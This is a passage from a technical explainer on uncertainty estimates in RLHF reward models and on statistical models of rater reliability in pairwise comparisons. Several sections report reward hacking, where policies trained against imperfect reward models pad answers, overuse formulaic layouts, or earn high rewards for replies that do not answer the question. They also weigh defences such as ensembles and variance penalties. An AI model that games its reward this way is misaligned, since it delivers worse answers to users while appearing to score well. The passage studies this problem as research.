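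Without the factor p(1 − p), H depends only on which answers the raters compared, not on which they chose. The uncertainty would be the same whether they had always preferred the formal answer or picked at random. Even with the factor included, the calculation treats the embedding as fixed and correct, so u covers only the uncertainty about how to weight its entries.

### Constants that look like disagreement

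The free constant in the rewards for each prompt does no harm in a single reward model, but it can differ between members of an ensemble. Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, while another gives them 12 and 11. Both put the first answer ahead by 1, yet the standard deviation of its reward across the two members is 7.1. Using the lowest reward for each answer would not help, because it would always come from the first member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in the Google study *Helping or Herding?* that minimums and medians are meaningless when the constants differ.

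Their solution is to add a small multiple of

(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

to the quantity that training minimises, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Adding a constant to both rewards changes their sum but not their difference, so this term centres each pair of rewards near zero without favouring either answer. In the example, both members would give 0.5 and −0.5, and the apparent disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* describes centring as crucial and often overlooked, although the researchers' own search for the best settings turned it off for some base models.

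With the Bayesian linear head, separate error bars can mislead as they did for soups A and B. In the example with two features, let answer A have z = (1, 1) and answer B have z = (0, 1). Each reward has an uncertainty of about 1, nearly all of it from the value of technical detail, a feature the answers have in equal amounts. The uncertainty about the gap between their rewards is √((z_A − z_B)ᵀH⁻¹(z_A − z_B)), which is only 0.1. For an ensemble, the corresponding uncertainty is the standard deviation of the gap across its members, and the constants also cancel from each member's gap.

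### Testing the uncertainty estimates

The ETH researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 62,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, and on two other collections of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from two families of language models. Qwen3 is a general-purpose family, and they used versions with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. To limit computation, the researchers tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They evaluated all the reward models on RewardBench, a public test consisting of pairs of answers with one labelled as better. It covers chat, difficult chat questions, safety and reasoning.

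One of their measures is the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated probability, find the difference between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. A group whose predictions average 80% and come true 70% of the time has a difference of 0.10. Because the researchers enter each comparison in both orders, a model that always predicted 50% would have a calibration error of zero but be useless for choosing answers.

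They therefore also measure how often a model is confidently right or wrong. Each answer gets an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of u, and a prediction counts as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.0 with u = 0.3, answer B has a reward of 0 with u = 0.1, and the multiple is 2. The intervals run from 0.4 to 1.6 and from −0.2 to 0.2, so the model confidently predicts A. If A is the better answer according to RewardBench, the prediction counts towards the confident-true rate; otherwise, it counts towards the confident-false rate.

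The researchers combine these rates into one score for ranking the methods. If a is the share of predictions that are correct, the score is

(confident-true rate)/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident-false rate)/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

For example, a model might get 70 of 100 comparisons right (40 confidently) and 30 wrong (5 confidently). Its score would be 0.40/0.76 − 0.05/0.44, or about 0.41.

The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which keep the embedding fixed, did much better with a Skywork base than with plain Qwen3. With plain Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the underlying network. The score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers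 attribute to overconfidence. Calibration errors were similar across methods and generally below 0.1.

The base model matters because a head cannot use information that is missing from the embedding. But the Skywork models had already been trained on 26 million comparisons, about 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, so their advantage may come largely from the extra preference data. The Bayesian head's u reflects those comparisons only through their effect on the embedding, so it is not the posterior uncertainty given all the data behind the rewards.

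The ranking of the methods depends partly on how wide the researchers made the intervals. They used 2 times u for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 times u for the Bayesian head. Wider intervals reduce both the confident-true and the confident-false rates. The overlap test also uses a separate interval for each answer, so it can count a well-supported preference as uncertain when the two rewards share most of their uncertainty.

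UltraFeedback's labels are AI-generated, as Liu and colleagues note, so a reward model trained on them estimates what an AI judge prefers, and u is uncertainty about that judge's preferences. An AI judge probably varies less than a crowd of people, so good calibration on such data may not carry over to human raters.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on predicting grades instead of choices. They measured each model's mean squared error on the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty, or on a random half if the model had no uncertainty estimate. Their own method predicts a range for each grade and uses held-out data to adjust the width of that range.

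| Data | No uncertainty estimate | Dropout | Ensemble | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The ensemble was far better than dropout on UltraFeedback but worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. This fits the finding from ETH that no method is always best. However, the methods also differ in the grades they predict, so a lower error could come from better predictions or better uncertainty estimates.

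### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Developers can use these estimates to decide which comparisons to collect next, but their use in training the language model has attracted the most attention. Training favours answers with high rewards, including those scored highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model scores 64 equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The error of the highest-scoring answer will be about +2.3 on average. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still be unreliable for the answers it scores highest. If training continues long enough, the rewards can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

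*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the rewards from an ensemble of reward models: using the average, using the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The table applies them to two invented answers, each scored by five reward models.

| Answer | Rewards from the five members | Average | Variance | Average − 0.5 × variance | Lowest |
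|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.016 | 1.99 | 1.8 |
| B | 0, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 1.08 | 0 |

B has the higher average because three members give it very high scores. With the penalty, A scores higher, so training would favour the answer on which the members' scores are closer together. This is a mistake when B really is better, since scores can also vary widely for an unusual but excellent answer.

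Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used its rewards as the measure of true quality. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement between people. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble consisted of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

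In one set of experiments, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models selected the one it scored highest. Ensembles improved the true quality of the selected answer over single reward models by about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. With noisy data, averaging the rewards still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest reward or subtracting the variance did not.

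In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small penalty (strength 0.01) for moving away from the starting model did prevent it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent over-optimisation, and the language model then improved much less.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical basis for choosing the multiple of the variance. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of the reward with a less favourable one, but has to pay a cost that grows with the size of the change. If c sets the price, the worst the adversary can do is reduce the reward to

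−c log E[e^(−r/c)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. For a bell curve, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. When c is very large, it approaches the average reward, and when c is close to zero, it approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. The three rules are therefore versions of one formula.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same c as in the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would leave nothing to tune. But with c = 0.01, the strength that worked in the 2023 experiments, the variance would be multiplied by 50. Answer B in the table would then get a reward of about −149, although no member gave it less than 0. The exact formula gives 0.02. They acknowledge that the bell-curve version is too pessimistic when c is small, and that the two penalties need not use the same c. They also calculate that a variance estimated from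 five members has a relative error of about 71%, so the size of the penalty is very uncertain.

The paper also includes a derivation with no adversary. Averaging over the uncertain reward in a standard Bayesian model of choosing good answers gives the mean plus the variance divided by 2c, which is a bonus for uncertainty. The penalty therefore does not follow from having a posterior. Someone who fully trusted the posterior and wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean. The reason to subtract a penalty is that the posterior may be wrong, especially about answers unlike those the raters compared.

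Instead of subtracting uncertainty, Pan and colleagues give uncertain answers less influence on training. Their proposal modifies a method that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. In their example, a concise, useful answer gets a reward of 8, and a padded answer gets 20 by mistake. The average of the group is 9, so training reinforces the padded answer with a weight of +1.66 and discourages the useful one with a weight of −0.15. They multiply each weight by

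s²/(s² + v),

where s² is an estimate of the real variation in quality within the group and v is the noise variance for that answer. This brings the padded answer's weight close to zero. But the formula still compares each answer with the ordinary average, which the padded answer has raised, so training continues to discourage the useful one.

They claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only the reward model's predictions. They also adjust the range widths on the assumption that new answers resemble the held-out data, and this assumption becomes less reliable as training changes the language model.

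Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train policies, with rewards discounted according to both the disagreement within an ensemble and the variation between annotators. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The tests were simulated decision and control tasks, so the size of the reduction is weak evidence about language models, which can produce a far wider range of outputs. The 2023 experiments are more relevant, but the largest reward model in their ensembles had 1.3 billion parameters. Those experiments support using a penalty but don't show how much it would help in a much larger system that learns from people.

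### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google got less encouraging results than Coste and colleagues. They used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, writing summaries and giving helpful answers. They trained language models from scratch with five random seeds, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size. On new comparisons from the same source, the 25 were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on summaries, the average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different initial training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

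Ensembles make use of disagreement among their reward models. Reward models from the same pretraining run disagreed less, and tended to overrate the answers that the others scored highest, so ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both worked better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts, those trained for good summaries wrote too much, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote too little. In one case, all the reward models in an ensemble gave a high reward to a long reply that did not answer the question.

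The reason is visible if we write the reward from member k as

r_k = r* + b + e_k,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all the members share, and e_k is the member's own error. The standard deviation across members depends only on the e_k, because r* and b are the same for everyone. Suppose the true reward of a padded answer is 0 and five members give it 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. The standard deviation is 0.07, but the average is wrong by 1.5. Subtracting half the variance would lower the reward by less than 0.01. Adding more members would make the average of the e_k smaller and leave b as it was.

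Members of an ensemble can share errors that come from the comparisons. If raters tend to choose the longer of two answers when they are in a hurry, every member trained on their choices will learn to reward length. Choices reversed at random tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a common bias does not. This may be part of the reason ensembles did better in the experiments with artificial raters.

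Shared errors can also come from the network. If two answers have the same embedding, each head gives them the same reward, even if one contains a serious mistake. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads, as one would expect if the heads shared errors from a common embedding. Using different initial training runs allows the members to vary even more, but these runs take a lot of compute, and the members still learn from the same raters.

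Even an exact posterior over all the parameters would not reveal a bias in the raters' choices if the model assumed the choices were unbiased. More comparisons from the same raters would narrow the posterior around the wrong reward. An analyst could detect the bias either with other evidence, such as more careful judgements of some of the same answers, or with a model in which raters can differ in how closely they follow the reward.

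## How a rater's reliability is modelled

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied medical records in which several doctors had answered the same question about a patient and nobody knew the true answer. They described each doctor by a table of error rates, such as the probability that the doctor records "fit for an anaesthetic" when the patient is unfit. They could have estimated these rates by counting if they had known the true answers, or used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each possible answer was true if they had known the rates. Since they knew neither, they used expectation–maximisation (EM), starting from a rough guess at the true answers and alternating between the two calculations until the results settled.

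Choices between two items need a different model, because they have no fixed right answer, even for a perfectly attentive rater. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a rater still picks the item with the lower reward 27% of the time when the reward gap d = r_i − r_j is 1. A surprising choice may therefore come from an unreliable rater or from the random variation the model already includes. To separate the two, researchers give each rater s a number that controls how strongly the rater's choices depend on d.

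### Guessing and flipping

Aczel and colleagues call their model BBQ, for Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality. Two of them worked at the time for Mabyduck, a company that offers this kind of analysis commercially. In BBQ, rater s follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_s and otherwise flips a coin:

P(s prefers i to j) = q_s σ(d) + (1 − q_s)/2.

If the gap is 2, an attentive rater (q_s = 1) prefers item i 88% of the time. A rater with q_s = 0.6 prefers it 73% of the time, and a rater with q_s = 0 prefers it 50% of the time.

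Chen, Bennett and colleagues had proposed an earlier model, Crowd-BT, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013). Here the rater forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, then reports it with probability η_s and reports the opposite otherwise:

P(s prefers i to j) = η_s σ(d) + (1 − η_s) σ(−d).

This is close to Dawid and Skene's table of error rates, with only two possible answers and the same error rate for both. The main difference is that the "true answer" here is drawn at random for each comparison, while in Dawid and Skene's model a patient's true condition is the same for every doctor.

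The two formulas look different but describe the same behaviour. Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), the flipping formula becomes

(2η_s − 1) σ(d) + (1 − η_s),

and setting η_s = (1 + q_s)/2 turns it into the guessing formula. A rater who guesses 40% of the time therefore produces the same choices as one who reverses 20% of them, because half the coin flips come out the way the rater would have answered anyway. More data could not tell the two apart.

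BBQ's likelihood is thus Crowd-BT's with η_s restricted to at least one half. Aczel and colleagues add different priors and a different way of fitting the model. Because of the restriction, BBQ cannot represent a rater who reverses most choices, but it avoids a problem with Crowd-BT. Changing the sign of every reward and replacing every η_s with 1 − η_s leaves all of Crowd-BT's probabilities unchanged, so one cannot tell from the choices alone whether a ranking is the right way up, or upside down with most raters answering in reverse.

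### Multiplying the gap

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, put the rater's number inside the logistic function:

P(s prefers i to j) = σ(β_s d).

The rationality parameter β_s multiplies the gap. With β_s = 0.5, a gap of 2 has the same effect as a gap of 1 under the ordinary model, so the rater prefers the better item 73% of the time. A rater with β_s = 0 guesses, and one with a negative β_s tends to choose the worse item. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with β_s between −1 and 1.

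Jin and colleagues also give a version for Thurstone's model, in which rater s prefers an item that is better by d with probability Φ(β_s d/√2). The rater's perception of each item's value fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1/β_s. A rater with β_s = 0.5 therefore has twice the standard deviation of one with β_s = 1, and prefers an item that is better by 1 unit 64% of the time instead of 76%.

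The rationality model differs most from the other two on easy pairs. A rater who guesses 40% of the time will choose the worse item in at least 20% of comparisons, however bad it is. Under the rationality model, any rater with a positive β_s almost never makes mistakes once the gap is large enough. The table compares two raters with the same error rate when the gap is 1.

| Reward gap | Errors with q_s = 0.6 (or η_s = 0.8) | Errors with β_s = 0.57 |
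|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 21% | 9% |
| 8 | 20% | 1% |

A few slips on easy pairs can therefore make the rationality model underestimate a rater's reliability on harder pairs. Suppose someone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, apart from clicking the wrong button once in 100 comparisons, all between items 8 units apart. The guessing model gives this rater a q_s of 0.98 and correctly predicts a 73% chance of preferring the better item when the gap is 1. The rationality model needs a β_s of about 0.57 to fit the slip, so it predicts 64%.

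Someone with poor eyesight might confuse similar photographs but never very different ones, and the guessing model would predict too many errors for them on easy pairs. Which model fits better depends on whether raters lose attention or have trouble seeing small differences. The organisers of FaceAge, a collection of judgements about which of two faces was older, removed raters who did badly on pairs with large age gaps. That check catches guessers well but would miss most people with a low but positive β_s. An analyst who expects both problems can use the combined formula q_s σ(β_s d) + (1 − q_s)/2, but must then estimate two numbers for every rater.

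### Biases towards a position or a group

In all these models, a rater's errors are unrelated to anything except the reward gap. Real errors often have a pattern. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of Pairwise Comparisons with Reduction of Biases*, proposed FactorBT, which replaces the coin flip with a biased choice. Shejole and colleagues give its formula as

P(s prefers i to j) = q_s σ(d) + (1 − q_s) σ(b_s · x),

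where q_s = σ(γ_s) for some number γ_s, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The list x describes features that should be irrelevant, such as which item was on the left, and b_s contains the rater's sensitivity to each of them. If b_s is zero, the second σ equals one half and FactorBT becomes the guessing model.

The variable x is 1 when item i is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. A rater with q_s = 0.2 and b_s = 4 judges by reward in 20% of comparisons and chooses the left-hand item in nearly all the others. If item i is better by 2 units, this rater prefers it 96% of the time when it is on the left and 19% of the time when it is on the right. An analyst who had not recorded the positions would see only the average, 58%, which the guessing model also predicts for q_s = 0.2.

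Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, deal with raters who favour or dislike a group of items. Their model, BARP, adds the bias to the reward gap:

P(s prefers i to j) = σ(d + θ_s(g_i − g_j)),

where g_i is 1 if item i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cheese from far away is better by 1 unit than a local one, but the rater overrates local cheese by 1 unit. The two effects cancel and the rater chooses each cheese half the time. Between two local cheeses, the bias makes no difference. BARP has no parameter for guessing, so it treats all raters as equally consistent and lets them differ only in what they favour.

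Biases for a group are harder to estimate than biases for a position. Items usually appear on both sides of the screen, so the analyst can compare how often the same item wins on the left and on the right. The same cheese can't be local in some comparisons and not in others, so the analyst can't make a similar comparison for a bias toward local cheese. If every rater overrated local cheese by 1 unit, they would choose exactly as unbiased raters who valued it 1 unit more would. The analyst can therefore estimate how the raters' biases differ, but has to assume something about the average bias, for instance that the θ_s average zero.

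### Fitting the guessing model

BBQ's fitting procedure follows the pattern of Dawid and Skene's. The analyst does not know which choices were guesses, so the algorithm estimates the probability that each one was informed, uses these probabilities to update its estimates for the raters and items, and repeats both steps. As in Caron and Doucet's method, λ_i = e^(r_i). Aczel and colleagues give each λ_i a Gamma(5, 0.1) prior and each q_s a Beta(10, 2) prior, which has a mean of 0.83 and peaks at 0.9.

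1. For every recorded choice, let y be the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice under the current λs. The probability that the choice was informed is γ = q_s y / (q_s y + (1 − q_s)/2).
2. For every rater, replace q_s with (sum of the rater's γs + 9)/(n_s + 10), where n_s is the number of comparisons the rater made. The 9 and the 10 come from the prior.
3. For every item, replace λ_i with (sum of the γs of its wins + 4)/(Σ_j m_ij/(λ_i + λ_j) + 0.1), where m_ij is the sum of the γs of all comparisons between i and j.

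The third step uses Caron and Doucet's formula for the peak of the posterior, except that each comparison counts as γ instead of 1. The algorithm stops when no item's score, calculated as 400 log λ_i, changes by more than 1 from one round to the next.

Suppose a rater with q_s = 0.8 makes a choice that has a probability of 90% under the current rewards. The probability that the rater makes an informed choice with this result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that the rater guesses it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability γ that the choice was informed is therefore 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. For a choice that has a probability of only 10% under the rewards, γ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. This is still sizeable because attentive raters also make some surprising choices.

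Suppose this rater has compared the same two items ten times, choosing the favourite eight times and the other item twice. The γs add up to 7.02 over the eight choices of the favourite and 0.89 over the other two, a total of 7.91. Step 2 raises q_s to (7.91 + 9)/20 = 0.85. Without the prior, it would have been 7.91/10 = 0.79.

The γs correct for guesses, which would otherwise make the two items look more alike than they are. They give choices that agree with the current rewards more influence on the next ones, so in the example the favourite has 80% of the raw wins but 89% of the γs. This feedback does not push the favourite's Bradley–Terry probability to 100%. If q_s is held at 0.8 and the prior on the λs is left out, the probability settles at 87.5%. Informed choices of the favourite then make up 0.8 × 87.5% = 70% of all choices, and guesses add another 10%, which matches the 80% in the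 record.

A round of EM never lowers the posterior density, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. It returns a single value for each q_s and λ_i, so estimating the uncertainty about a rater's reliability requires another calculation.

The prior has a large influence on q_s for raters with few comparisons. The next table shows the q_s that the algorithm settles on for three raters if the rewards are fixed and every pair has a favourite with a Bradley–Terry probability of 90%.

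| Comparisons | Chooses the favourite 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The rater in the middle column behaves like a pure guesser, whose true q_s is 0, but ten comparisons lower the estimate only to 0.76. In the image-compression study analysed by Aczel and colleagues, raters made about 36 comparisons each. Many pairs were presumably closer than 90 to 10, and close pairs provide less evidence about who is guessing. A stronger prior can make BBQ less accurate. With Beta(200, 2), which makes almost every rater look attentive, BBQ identified the best compression method in 80% of resampled datasets, compared with 99% for Beta(10, 2).

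### Fitting the rationality model

Shejole and colleagues fit the rationality model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. Because β_s and the rewards multiply each other inside the logistic function, the likelihood can have several peaks, and no simple formula locates them. BoRaEM uses imaginary data, as Caron and Doucet's sampler does, but with a different distribution, the Pólya–Gamma. This replaces the logarithm of σ with a parabola that touches it at the current estimate and lies below it elsewhere.

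For each comparison, let d now be the winner's reward minus the loser's, so that d is negative when the item with the lower reward won. The curvature of the parabola depends on the current value of β_s d:

κ = tanh(β_s d/2)/(2β_s d),

or 1/4 if β_s d is zero. The algorithm starts with every β_s at 0.8. It calculates the κs, then alternates between two updates. With the rewards held fixed, the new β_s is

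β_s = Σ d / (2 Σ κd²),

where the sums run over the rater's comparisons. With the βs held fixed, finding the best rewards is a weighted least-squares problem, which a computer solves as a set of linear equations. After several alternations, the algorithm recalculates the κs and starts again.

Suppose a rater has compared four pairs of items that are 1 unit apart and chosen the better item three times. The sum of the ds is 3 − 1 = 2. With β_s = 0.8, each κ is 0.2375, so the new β_s is 2/(8 × 0.2375) = 1.05. If the rewards stay the same, further rounds bring it to 1.10, which gives the rater a 75% chance of choosing the better item. The researchers also give β_s a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This lowers the estimate to 0.51, because four comparisons are weak evidence that the rater is not guessing.

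Unlike in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the choices don't determine the scale of the rewards when β_s multiplies the reward gap instead of mixing in random choices. Doubling every reward and halving every β_s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so only the product of β_s and the reward gap is identifiable. For example, a gap of 1 with β_s = 1 and a gap of 2 with β_s = 0.5 both give a 73% probability of choosing the item with the higher reward.

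BoRaEM sets the scale by convention. After each round, it subtracts the average reward from every reward, divides the results by the square root of their average square, and multiplies every β_s by that square root. The rewards then have a typical size of 1, whatever the items are. We can therefore compare the βs of two raters within one analysis, but not across analyses. If someone judges four nearly identical soups and then four very different ones, their β_s will be much larger the second time, even if their palate has not changed.

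The guessing model has a milder form of this problem. In principle, q_s can be separated from the rewards because it limits the rater's accuracy, but this limit is visible only in pairs with large reward gaps. The better item wins 54.9% of the time with q_s = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, and 55.0% of the time with q_s = 1 and a gap of 0.2. If all the items are close in reward, the analyst can tell which raters are more reliable than others but can learn little about how reliable each one is.

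The signs of the rewards and the βs are also ambiguous, as in Crowd-BT, because reversing every reward and every β_s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Starting all the βs at a positive value steers the algorithm towards the solution in which raters mostly choose the better item. Shejole and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for needing comparisons with known answers to set its starting values, although they ran it with every η_s starting at 0.7.

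Shejole and colleagues prove a theorem about the step in which BoRaEM updates the βs and the rewards. They arrange the products β_s r_j in a grid with one row per rater and one column per item, and treat each comparison as a measurement of the difference between two entries in a row. Under certain conditions, every local optimum of the step lies close to the best one, so the alternating updates cannot settle far from it. The theorem does not show that the full algorithm reaches the global maximum of the likelihood.

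The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. It assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so no two can differ by more than 0.2. With β_s between −1 and 1, every choice probability then lies between 45% and 55%. BoRaEM rescales rewards to a typical size of 1, which breaks the theorem's assumption about their range.

Two other conditions are hard to satisfy together. The number of comparisons must far exceed the number of raters times the number of items, since the required number grows as 1/δ² and δ must be below 0.002. But no rater's comparisons may form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, so each rater can compare at most K − 1 different pairs among K items. Experiments give better evidence that BoRaEM does not get stuck. On the 250,249 comparisons in FaceAge, its accuracy hardly depended on the starting value of the βs.

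### Five raters

Suppose a study has five raters. The first guesses, the second always picks the item on the left, and the third has misread the instructions and picks the worse item. The fourth is careful but makes only a few comparisons, and the fifth is an expert in one subject who guesses in all the others. The table shows each rater's estimated reliability, assuming that the software assigns items to the left and right at random.

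| Rater | Guessing model (BBQ) | Flipping model (Crowd-BT) | Rationality model (BoRaEM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | q_s falls towards 0 | η_s near 0.5 | β_s near 0 |
| Always picks left | q_s falls towards 0 | η_s near 0.5 | β_s near 0 |
| Reverser | q_s falls towards 0 | η_s below 0.5 | β_s negative |
| Careful, few comparisons | near the prior's peak, 0.9 | near the prior | pulled towards 0 |
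| Expert in one subject | an average over subjects | an average over subjects | an average over subjects |

Given enough comparisons, all three models handle the guesser easily. FactorBT also handles guessing, but BARP cannot represent it. If the analyst ignores positions, the person who always picks left produces the same record as the guesser, and only FactorBT can distinguish the two. Random placement is very important here because if the study always put a new recipe on the left and the old one on the right, this rater would seem to prefer the new recipe every time. Even FactorBT could not correct for this, because the new recipe would never appear on the right.

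A reverser's choices contain as much information as an attentive rater's if the analyst knows to reverse them. Crowd-BT and BoRaEM can reverse them, while BBQ can at most ignore them. However, reversers may be rare and are hard to identify. Aczel and colleagues report that some raters who had not passed a screening test agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and describe this as systematic disagreement. These raters made about 33 comparisons each. Over that many comparisons, a guesser's agreement has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points and falls below 50% about half the time, so a figure slightly under 50% is not evidence of reversal. A rater with the opposite taste would also get a negative β_s without having made any mistake.

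Shejole and colleagues added simulated versions of these first three raters to FaceAge until they made up 44% of the total. BoRaEM and the models of Jin and colleagues kept their accuracy best, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and BARP lost a lot. The test conditions were favourable, because the simulated raters behaved in exactly the ways the models were built to handle, or in ways that are indistinguishable from those under the models.

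The reliability estimate for a careful newcomer depends mostly on the prior. Before any comparisons, BBQ's estimate is 0.9, close to full reliability, and BoRaEM's is 0, the value for a guesser. If the rewards are known and the newcomer chooses the item that is better by 1 unit, BBQ's estimate stays at 0.90 and BoRaEM's rises to 0.40. BBQ's prior suits a study with mostly attentive raters and BoRaEM's suits one with many fraudulent accounts, but neither estimate is based on much evidence about this person. A full posterior would show this uncertainty. BBQ's Beta(10, 2) prior has a standard deviation of 0.10, which one comparison hardly changes.

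More comparisons would not solve the expert's problem, because the expert's reliability varies by subject. Suppose half the pairs are about chemistry, which the expert knows, and half are about history. In every pair, the Bradley–Terry probability of the favourite is 90%. The expert chooses the favourite 90% of the time in chemistry and 50% of the time in history, or 70% overall. The guessing model then gives a q_s of 0.5, which is too low for chemistry and too high for history. An analyst can give each rater a separate q_s for each subject, but each estimate then uses fewer comparisons. With 36 comparisons split evenly, each subject has 18, and the Beta(10, 2) prior would still make the expert look moderately reliable on history.

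## How reliability becomes a weight

A rater's estimated reliability affects the rewards only by determining how much weight that rater's choices get. The right weight is easiest to calculate for a single pair of items, A and B, one of which really is better. The calculation assumes that each rater s picks the better item with a known probability p_s, independently of the other raters, and that before any votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better item.

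A vote for A has probability p_s if A is better and 1 − p_s if B is better. By Bayes' rule, the vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p_s/(1 − p_s), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds that A is better) = (sum of w_s over votes for A) − (sum of w_s over votes for B), where w_s = ln(p_s/(1 − p_s)).

Choosing the item with the larger total gives the most accurate decision. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If all the raters are equally reliable and better than chance, the rule reduces to a majority vote.

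| Rater's accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

If one rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and three raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B, the total weight is 2.20 for A and 1.22 for B. Applying σ to the difference gives a probability of 0.73 that A is better, although the majority chose B. It would take six of the 60% raters to outweigh the 90% rater.

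This result depends on knowing the accuracies. If the expert is right only 70% of the time, the probability that A is better falls to 0.41 and the majority should have won. Errors in the estimated accuracy matter most near 100%, because the weight grows without limit there. A rater who answered all ten test questions correctly has an observed accuracy of 100%, which would let them overrule any number of other raters. With a uniform prior on p_s, the posterior mean is 11/12 and the weight is 2.40. For a single pair, the posterior mean is the correct value to put into the formula, as long as the raters' accuracies are independent under the posterior.

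### Raters who copy one another

Adding the weights is also correct only if the raters make their errors independently. If the three raters who chose B worked separately, the probability that all three choose B is 0.6³ = 0.216 when B is better and 0.4³ = 0.064 when A is better, so their votes multiply the odds in favour of B by 3.4. If two of them copied the third, the three count as one rater. The probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, the factor is only 1.5, and the probability that A is better is 0.86 instead of 0.73.

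Raters can make the same errors without copying. They may all have read the same misleading instructions, or share a bias such as the one towards longer answers. If every two raters' votes have a correlation of ρ that does not come from the quality of the items, the average of n votes is about as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred raters are worth 4.8 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than 5. Weights based on each rater's accuracy leave this problem untouched, because accuracy measures how often a rater is wrong and not whether the others are wrong at the same time.

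### Weights inside a reward model

Under the rationality model, the log-odds weight for a pair with a reward gap of d is β_s d, so a rater with twice the β_s should have twice the weight on every pair. Under the guessing model, the ratio between two raters' weights changes with the gap. Someone who guesses 40% of the time should have 57% of an attentive rater's weight when the gap is 1 but only 17% when it is 8, because the attentive rater almost never makes mistakes on such an easy pair.

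A reward model does not count votes one pair at a time. Training adjusts all the rewards together to make the recorded choices more probable, and each comparison pulls on the rewards of its two items. If d is the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one, the comparison contributes ln σ(β_s d) to the log-likelihood. The pull is the derivative of this with respect to d:

β_s (1 − σ(β_s d)).

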